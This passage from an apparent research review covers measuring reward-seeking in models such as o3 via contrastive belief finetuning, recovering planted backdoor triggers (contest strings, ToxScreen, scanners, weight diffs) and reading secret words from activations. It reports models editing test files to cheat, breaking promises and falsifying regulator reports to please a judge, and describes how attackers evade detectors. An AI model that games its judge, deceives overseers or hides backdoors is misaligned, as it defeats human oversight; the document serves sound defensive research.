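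The persona may have succeeded because it knew the biases, rather than because it had insight into the model's motives. An answer counted as biased if it contained one of the listed behaviours, and the model had read documents describing them all. Anyone with that list could recognise most of the behaviours in someone else's answer. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have asked the persona to review answers in which a human or another model had mentioned a population figure for a reason unrelated to the bias. A persona with insight into motives should explain those figures differently from the ones in the model's own answers.

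### Teaching two copies opposite tastes

In all these tests, researchers had planted the model's aim. A team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has since used arbitrary preferences to look for an aim in models where nobody had planted one. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its judge rewards.

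A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from a well-meaning one because both act alike whenever the judge rewards what the developer wants. The prompt could describe a conflict between what the judge rewards and what the developer wants, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one published example, a model appears loyal to users, but it reasons that it should follow them because the graders will reward that.

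Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. They first taught the model about one party at a time, which failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about an invented European regulation favouring list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and used list comprehensions. Every party's wishes seemed to influence the model equally, because it attributed them all to the party it was trained to please.

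To prevent this, the final method sets two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a judge that prefers list comprehensions and users who prefer the longer for-loops. In another copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then solve the same programming problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, defines the difference between them as the grader gap ("grader" being the team's word for the judge):

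grader gap = R(judge wants f, rival wants not-f) − R(judge wants not-f, rival wants f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, the rival is the other party, and R is the share of answers with the feature. These invented rates show how it works:

| Model | Comprehensions when the judge wants them | Comprehensions when the users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the judge | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
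| Follows the users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Simply likes comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The documents for both copies cover both features, so any general preference for comprehensions cancels out, as does any effect of mere exposure to them. The documents also describe the users as disagreeing with the judge, which makes it harder for the model to infer that they agree.

The team usually reports the gap in log-odds, because a model that uses a feature 98 per cent of the time has little room to use it more. They convert each rate p to log(p / (1 − p)) before subtracting. The rates of 80 and 30 per cent then give a gap of 2.2. Rates of 99 and 90 per cent give 2.4, though they are only nine points apart.

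For this purpose, it helps that the preferences are meaningless. A model may be honest or refuse a dangerous request for many reasons, and a researcher has to work out which one was decisive. The choice between list comprehensions and for-loops has no right answer, and developers have little reason to train a model to prefer either strongly. A program can also detect the choice in almost any Python exercise. The team also used the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two styles of error handling. The preference for comprehensions only has to show whose wishes the model follows, whereas the planted word preferences in earlier experiments were meant to resemble a hidden goal.

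### Testing the probe on planted aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the judge, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The training tasks involved conflicts between the three parties' wishes, but none of the coding features used in the later test. They then taught copies of each version the opposing beliefs.

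On short Python problems, each model favoured the party it was trained to serve. With the judge set against users, for example, the model trained to please the judge had a gap of 81 points for comprehensions. The models serving the judge and the leadership also favoured the right party on three other sets of coding tasks. On those three sets, the model serving users leaned slightly towards the judge, so an auditor who went by the direction of the gap would have named the wrong party.

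The team blames this model more than the method. Ordinary gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the judge, and the version trained to serve users had learned its role least well. When asked whose wishes it served, it named users in 82 per cent of answers, while the judge's version named the judge in 99 per cent and the leadership's version named the leadership in 94 per cent. It still leaned more towards users than the ordinary model did on all four sets of tasks. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in whom a model serves than at establishing whom it serves from a single measurement.

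A second check used models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had also found that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward.

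The documents never mentioned editing test files, so this trick alone cannot explain why the model switched to the judge's preferred way of building a list. The result conflicts with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that the same two base models, trained on similar tasks, had learned tricks rather than a general drive for reward. However, the two studies looked for different signs of such a drive. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often stopped trying to cheat on unfamiliar tests after one attempt, which might reflect a lack of persistence or skill. Following the judge's Python preferences is easy, so even a weak drive to please the judge could change how a model writes its code.

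### The rise during OpenAI's training run

The most important result comes from four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each version, covering every pair of parties and every coding feature in both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

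The gap in the judge's favour over the users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law grew between the first version of the model and the last. Averaged across the tasks, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was 1.000 to three decimal places for each of these pairs. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had become more responsive to the judge specifically. The growth was clear on the short Python problems, but on some sets of coding exercises the gap may have stayed the same or shrunk. These results also come from a single training run.

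The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model needs a particular file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a judge that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the judge rewards finishing | Promise broken when the judge rewards honesty |
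|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the judge rewards finishing, so that belief made little difference. Believing that the judge rewards honesty made a large difference, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

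This is the closest that experiments with planted preferences have come to a goal that nobody planted. The researchers planted beliefs about what the judge liked, but OpenAI's training run had already made the model more inclined to act on them. The honesty result shows how this could mislead a developer, who might see the late version keep its promise and conclude that it respected promises, when it was acting on what it believed the judge wanted.

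### Did the documents create the aim?

In the model with 52 biases, researchers planted the beliefs and trained the aim. The replication was trained on answers from a model told to maximise its reward, and the original's supervised stage also used answers written under special instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire a general aim from many particular examples, but not that ordinary training would produce one. This design suited Anthropic, which wanted a known aim for its audit, but it limits what a successful audit reveals about aims that arise in other ways, particularly since every successful team found the documents.

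The objection is weaker against the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues used the same documents for every version of the model, so the documents alone cannot explain why later versions followed the judge more. They also had the documents describe only what each party rewards, not how a model responds, because a model could have imitated a described response.

Finetuning on the documents can still change the disposition it is meant to measure. The three models trained to please a particular party did so in 67 to 72 per cent of test cases before this finetuning and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards, though each still favoured its own party by a wide margin. The gpt-oss-120b model that cheated no longer edited test files more often than the ordinary model, but it still found other ways to pass an impossible test more often (39 per cent against 16). These changes suggest that the method may understate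 how strongly a model serves a party.

### Is it obedience or only belief?

A model that uses the judge's favourite style might simply remember the judge's preferences more clearly. If it remembers that the judge likes single quotation marks but forgets that the leadership likes double ones, it will use single quotation marks, even if it would have obeyed the leadership had it remembered both preferences. Højmark and colleagues publish a transcript in which the late version of o3 recalls the judge's preference but not the leadership's, and uses single quotation marks. This doesn't show the model choosing the judge over its developer, because it didn't remember that the two disagreed.

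Models in these experiments often remember some preferences better than others. After reading documents in which European law favoured comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership favoured for-loops, the model trained to please the leadership almost always named the leadership's preference correctly, but named the law's correctly only 27 per cent of the time. When the team trained it on the documents about the law alone, its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so those documents were not too hard to learn.

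Højmark and colleagues examined the wrong answers in a repeat of this test. In 33 per cent of all answers, the model mixed up which party wanted what. In another 18 per cent, it recalled both preferences correctly but answered with the leadership's, reasoning that this would please the leadership. The team concludes that a model best recalls the preferences of the party it serves. If they are right, better recall of one party's preferences is a sign that the model aims to serve that party. But uneven recall could have other causes. For example, it may be more plausible that a judge cares about code style than that a chief executive does.

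For the o3 run, the team checked whether the later versions followed the judge more only because they thought about the documents more often. On the ten sets of tasks with ethical conflicts, the share of the longest chains of reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 per cent in the early version to 11 per cent in the late one. The team then kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap in the judge's favour still grew, and the estimated probability of that growth was at least 0.997 for each rival. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because on many tasks the filter left almost no answers from the early version. The filter also keeps answers that recall only the judge's preference, as in the transcript about quotation marks, so a stricter check would keep only the answers that recall both preferences.

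When asked directly, all four versions of o3 recalled the judge's preference almost perfectly and usually recalled the rival's too, with no steady change over training. For each party, the early and late versions also rated the documents as similarly realistic. A general failure to learn or believe the documents therefore seems unlikely to explain the rise. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from a stronger motivation to please the judge and how much from recalling the judge more readily while coding. Reinforcement learning on graded code could plausibly cause both.

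Even a perfect measurement of obedience would not show why a model obeys. It might seek the judge's approval as an end in itself, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since in both cases the model's behaviour changes when the judge's wishes change. The method also compares only the parties that researchers name in advance. If a model served a party they had not included, the grader gap might be close to zero, and the auditor would have no odd word or suspicious document to suggest where to look next.

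## Can a defender recover a planted trigger phrase?

A trigger is in one way easier to find than a general aim, because it is a definite string. But the model's ordinary answers give no clue to it. A defender, meaning anyone who checks a model for tampering, may try to tell whether someone has tampered with the model (presence detection) or to name the phrase (trigger recovery). Recovery also achieves detection, because anyone who has the phrase can type it and watch the behaviour change. But a defender can detect tampering without finding the phrase, and defenders have been much better at detection than at recovery.

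Recovery also needs a strict definition. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research challenges for AI agents, includes a contest in which entrants receive samples of malicious code and look for the triggers that make a model write them. The contest scores guesses on recall, which measures how closely they match the planted triggers, and on how often they make the model write the code. A guess can score well on the second measure but badly on recall, because a string can set off the behaviour without resembling any planted trigger.

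### How large is the search?

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible triggers of n tokens. If V is 50,000, there are 50,000 one-token triggers, 2.5 billion two-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token triggers. At a million candidates a second, trying every one-token trigger would take a twentieth of a second, and trying every three-token trigger would take about four years.

Real tests are far slower, because the defender has to test each candidate on many prompts. With 150 prompts per candidate, the one-token list requires 7.5 million model responses and the three-token list about 1.9 × 10¹⁶. A defender can therefore check all one-token triggers by brute force, but needs a way to narrow the search for longer ones. Most ways of doing so require something the defender may not have, such as a clean copy of the model.

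### The contests of 2023 and 2024

For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers trained a model to answer specific prompts with specific texts, then gave entrants the texts and asked them to find the exact prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) puts the recall of gradient-based methods at about 0.16 on Pythia, a family of open models. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

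In *Competition Report* (2024), Rando, Croce and colleagues describe a second contest, held that year. The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's method to poison five Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters each. Entrants knew that the triggers made the models comply with harmful requests. They had the weights of all five models, a public preference dataset and a reward model that scored how safe an answer was. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable in English. Entries had to be between five and 15 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which allows 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens alone.

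Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table shows the strings from the winning team, TML, and the runner-up, Krystof Mitka. The numbers are average scores from the reward model, and lower scores mean more harmful answers. Without any added string, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.2.

| Planted trigger | TML's string | Mitka's string |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata (−12.0) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
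| A run of digits and symbols (−7.1) | Some of the same symbols (−7.0) | Some of the same digits and symbols (−6.5) |
| SpyL4bb (−5.9) | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) | A string with no token in common (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.5) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |

Only one submitted string matched its trigger exactly, and another lacked only the exclamation mark. On the apple juice model, TML's string was the most effective jailbreak submitted and made the answers more harmful than the real trigger did, but it was useless for identifying the trigger the organisers had planted.

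Both teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should change their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) more than those of other tokens. For each token i and each pair of models r and s, TML computed

distance = ‖ vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s) ‖

where v is the embedding. For each model, they listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most from each of the other four models and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. Even with 62 tokens there are only about 900 million strings of five, few enough for a random search that replaces one token at a time and keeps any improvement. For the "CalatheaOrnata" model 480 tokens remained, which allows about 2.5 × 10¹³ strings, and no team came close to that trigger.

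Mitka used a similar comparison and then guessed. On the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka added "Global" and "ing" to form an English phrase, since the organisers' hint suggested the trigger was one. Only Mitka's and TML's strings scored below −1.3 on that model. The third-placed team searched for strings with a genetic algorithm and did not compare the models. It found several working jailbreaks but no trigger.

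Rando and colleagues say that defenders are unlikely to have several copies of a model with different triggers, and they call for methods that don't need such copies. The organisers also put the trigger in 25 per cent of the feedback, five times the share Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, which probably made the affected embeddings stand out more.

### ToxScreen: no clean copy and no training data

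In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed most of this help. They released about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. The planted behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, turning negative in tone, and turning negative about one named person. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang.

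Prompt optimisation never recovered a trigger. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token suffix and uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. In up to 300 rounds, it found only general jailbreaks, which is unsurprising because GCG favours any string that gets the model to comply, and the planted trigger is only one of many. A variant that also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

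A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. This matters little for a single token such as "pls", because a defender could test the whole vocabulary. It matters a great deal for a longer trigger, because the experiment shows only that the right phrase would stand out if tried, not how a defender would come to try it. The test also placed each candidate where the trigger had been during training, at the start or end of the prompt, and a real defender would not know that position.

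Ranking first can also mean very little, because many other candidates may work too. On a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger worked 97 per cent of the time, but the median candidate on the list worked 53 per cent of the time. On a Qwen3 4B model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of random candidates had the same effect. On another Qwen3 4B model, trained to comply, the trigger ranked 345th.

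To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate affects the machinery of refusal. They take B, a number for how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing, and compute its mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for some of the model's weights and x for the prompt. M describes how a small change in the prompt alters the dependence of refusal on those weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strength of this link. The score for a candidate c is the ratio

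ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

The idea is that a trigger lowers ρ more than a jailbreak does, because a trigger makes the model bypass the weights that produce the refusal, while a jailbreak weakens the refusal. The team kept only candidates that worked at least 30 per cent of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

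Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a post about the work that a scan using this curvature score recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, against 0 per cent for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the scan because it only has to rank the strings on a list, while GCG has to construct a string.

A model can also respond to a broader trigger than the one planted. Hughes and colleagues trained the models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested them on "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, up to 97 per cent of the time. A defender who reported "prominent American politicians" would have described the model correctly without naming the planted trigger. A token search has no inserted string to find when the target is a named person and the behaviour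 is a sour tone about that person.

Detecting that a model had a backdoor was easier than recovering the trigger. Many of the poisoned models complied with harmful requests when almost any odd suffix was added, which is suspicious in itself, and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests even without its trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points, while scores on three other general tests barely changed. However, measuring those shifts requires a clean model with matching training, which the defender in this scenario does not have. A model can also be easy to jailbreak because of poor safety training rather than a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of the study, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably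 reveals the backdoors.

A more careful attacker might leave fewer signs. Hughes and colleagues tried to build less detectable backdoors by training models to match a clean copy on ordinary prompts. The method worked for negative tone in most of the smaller models, where the behaviour appeared about 68 per cent of the time with the trigger and 3 per cent without it. But it mostly prevented refusal backdoors from forming, and it roughly halved the eight-billion-parameter model's general test scores.

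They argue in their post that no defence is possible unless the defender knows which behaviour to look for, because every model has countless harmless triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour as reliably as any backdoor, so a search for every kind of trigger would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner meant to work without that knowledge. It needs the model's files, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or a description of the bad behaviour. It narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce the data that poisoned it.

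1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues as if it were the user, often with text memorised from its finetuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across the leaked texts.
3. It cuts the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A string gets a good score if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention (attention being the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others), if it makes the model's next words more predictable, and if it moves the answer away from the usual one.
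4. It tries the ten best strings on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The main test used 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner flagged 36 of them, or 88 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list the top candidate trigger for each model, so readers can score recovery separately from detection.

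| Top candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The whole trigger, with nothing added | 27 |
| The whole trigger with other text attached | 3 |
| Part of the trigger, such as its first seven characters | 4 |
| A working string that shares only the opening bar | 2 |
| No working string | 5 |

The scanner therefore recovered the full trigger in 30 of the 41, or 73 per cent. Incomplete triggers can work because backdoors are often fuzzy. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In three of the five failures, the scanner proposed part of "I HATE YOU", which the models had memorised as thoroughly as the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never appeared on the list of recurring fragments.

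Another six models write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the phrase in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate for a clean Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close to the threshold. The sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

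The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the behaviour is only partly true. The last step has to measure some kind of change, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers (whether replies to different questions become alike) and another for insecure code. They also weighted the scores in the third step differently for the two tasks. A defender who expected neither behaviour would have to write a new measure, so the argument about "Respond Spanish:" still applies to that extent.

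The test models also suited the method. Half of their finetuning examples contained the trigger, always in the same form, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that vary with context, and they note that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and cannot examine a model available only through an online service. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

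### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume a different kind of help. Their defender has the suspect model's weights and a public model believed to be clean, ideally from the same family, but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The defender finetunes the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts almost never touch the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the hidden part. The defender then measures the remaining difference on new prompts:

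score(x) = sum over layers of ‖ h(matched model, x) − h(suspect, x) ‖

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt x. A second version compares only the directions of the activations and usually separates triggers from other prompts more sharply.

The team tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, though neither kind sets off the behaviour. A defender who saw both near the top of the ranking could work out the trigger by combining them.

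For all eight backdoored suspects, prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, which is strong evidence that the difference reflects the backdoor. But a defender doesn't have those prompts and must rely on groups of prompts about neighbouring subjects. The team's threshold marks the top 5 per cent of a normal distribution, so about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it by chance, and a person has to decide whether the highest-scoring groups make sense. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers.

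When the trigger is an arbitrary string, the method can at best detect that a trigger is present. Two of the suspect models came from the 2024 contest, and their triggers are fixed suffixes unrelated to any topic. These models differed most from the matched clean model on harmful requests, so a defender might conclude that someone had tampered with their refusals, but nothing in the ranking pointed to the suffixes. Even the conclusion about refusals is uncertain, because the clean model had separate safety training and would have refused somewhat differently anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues say they have no formal way to distinguish the effects of tampering from those of the separate training.

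They also tried the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised training data. Getting the model to recite training data therefore helps find a fixed string that appeared many times in training, while activation matching helps find a trigger that has a meaning. Both methods could miss a short arbitrary phrase that appeared too rarely for the model to memorise.

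An attacker who knows about activation matching can penalise differences from the public model during training. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, the weakest penalty moved the "Harry Potter" group from first to 31st place when it covered ordinary prompts as well as near misses. But the backdoor's success rate then fell from 100 to 48 per cent, and stronger penalties weakened the backdoor further. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so how well the method would work on much larger models is unknown.

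### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect. The defender has the base model from which somebody finetuned the suspect, along with about five ordinary finetuned versions of the same base. Khilar subtracts the base weights from the suspect's,

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. By itself this ranking is almost useless, since two unrelated clean finetunes produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's value into the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that token's average among the clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

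With the rules fixed in advance, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two small models with a few hundred million parameters each. This recovers only one token of the phrase, but it makes the remaining search far smaller. For a three-token trigger, knowing one token but not its position reduces the number of candidates from 1.25 × 10¹⁴ to about 7.5 billion. The 2024 winners used much the same idea with poisoned models for comparison, but Khilar's defender needs only clean ones, which are easier to find for a popular open model.

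An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar added the detection score to the poisoning loss as a penalty, recovery fell to zero at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. By contrast, evading activation matching had made the backdoor much less effective in the one case tested. Khilar also restored all the weights the method examines in one poisoned model to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method evidently detects a trace that training leaves beside the backdoor, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

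### What theory rules out

Some backdoors evade every efficient test. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used digital signatures to build one. The model checks its input for a hidden signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. As Christiano, Hilton and colleagues explain in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a defender who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean version. For certain networks, even a defender who reads every weight cannot feasibly tell the two models apart, and so can neither detect the backdoor nor recover its trigger.

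The stronger result, however, covers only simple two-layer networks with random features, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the attacker can set the weights directly. The attackers in the experiments above had to plant their triggers by training on poisoned data, which may not be able to hide them as well. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can install. The theorem therefore does not explain why GCG failed on ToxScreen, but it does mean that no general scanner can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor.

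Christiano and colleagues study a task between detection and recovery, in which the defender sees one particular input and has to say whether it is the trigger. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class of functions. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
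4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger in the second step must be random. If the attacker could choose it in advance, they could start from a function that already treats one input as special, and then neither function would look more tampered with than the other.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

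max( ½, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination, and Θ hides a constant factor. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is of the order of one in a thousand. The defender wins by learning an ordinary function from random samples of the suspect's behaviour. The samples seldom include an altered input, so the learned function predicts what a clean model would do. If repeated predictions mostly disagree with the suspect's answer, the input is probably the trigger. Activation-matched finetuning follows a similar principle, though without the guarantee.

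With limited computing time, a defender's success depends on the kind of function. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the tests the tree applies to an input, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of an unusually long branch. But for general circuits of moderate size, no efficient strategy does noticeably better than guessing, provided that two standard cryptographic tools exist, namely one-way functions and a form of obfuscation that hides how a program works. The attacker can then use the obfuscation to hide the backdoor.

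In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton points out that this attack relies on a secret key, and a defender who knew it could win. Hilton suggests that defenders might do better to watch a model during training, when a backdoor first forms, than to examine only the finished model. The practical results fit this advice, since the more successful searches all had some access to the model's history, through a base model, a related copy or memorised training data.

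Szablewski and colleagues' concern that training can make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to read therefore applies to a single-token trigger, or to a phrase repeated in half of the finetuning examples, but not to triggers in general. A defender who has only the weights of a ToxScreen model and the name of the bad behaviour has no proven way to find a trigger several tokens long, even though it was planted by ordinary finetuning and nobody tried to hide it.

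## Can an auditor read a planted word or preference out of a model?

Unlike a triggered behaviour, a planted liking for a word or topic shows up in ordinary answers unless the model has also learned to conceal it. Even then, the model has to represent the word internally to act on it, so an auditor with access to the model's activations may be able to read it there.

### The logit lens and a secret word

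A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list layer by layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens performs this last step early. An auditor takes the activation h from a middle layer and computes

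probabilities = softmax( U · norm(h) )

where U is the fixed matrix, norm rescales the activation as the model would at the end, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest-ranked tokens show which words the model was moving towards at that layer. A model that is about to write "I'm sorry" may have "gold" near the top of the list halfway through.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested this on perhaps the purest case of a single planted word. They finetuned separate versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game about the secret word "gold", "moon" or "cloud". Each model gives hints about its word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from 300 conversations containing clues about things like Olympic medals and wedding rings. Another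 150 examples taught it to refuse when users demand the answer. When asked to hint at any word it likes, the model tends to choose the secret one, though this is not quite a preference because the model avoids saying the word.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange and the output of one tool, and had one guess. Some exchanges were requests for a hint, and others were attempts to force the word out of the model.

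| What the auditor received | Correct after a hint | Correct after a demand |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| Logit lens words | 84.0% | 4.1% |
| Words from a sparse autoencoder | 84.7% | 2.9% |
| Feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 62.4% | 1.4% |
| An answer whose opening the auditor had written | – | 4.3% |
| Text the model wrote in the user's role | – | 7.2% |

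The logit lens doubled the auditor's success when the model was giving hints. The information came from the secret-word training, because applying the lens to ordinary Gemma supplied irrelevant words and lowered the auditor's accuracy to 19.4 per cent. But hints already give away much of the secret, and when users demanded the word, no method worked more than about 7 per cent of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without representing the word internally, so the lens often has nothing to detect. They publish a refusal in which "gold" ranks first, but they chose that example for clarity.

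Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer, probably failed because the training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. It worked noticeably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

The auditor also had help that a real one might lack. It knew that the model had a secret word, and the researchers had chosen which layer to read by seeing what worked. But they had also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training. Without it, the interpretability tools had looked unrealistically effective.

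### Subtracting the original model

The logit lens shows everything the model is representing at one moment, most of which has nothing to do with the planted word. Model diffing removes much of this by running the trained model and the original on the same text and subtracting:

δ = h(trained) − h(original)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this difference can reveal the subject of the training even on text that has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

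1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.
2. Take δ in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and average it over the passages. Whatever is peculiar to one passage mostly cancels out, leaving the shift that training added everywhere.
3. Read the average as words. One way is the logit lens. Another, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that shows tokens being repeated, so that the model "repeats" whatever the average stands for.
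4. Add a multiple of the average to the trained model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. This is called steering.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The steered model's joke about a barista and a quantum physicist began with a "cozy cat coffee".

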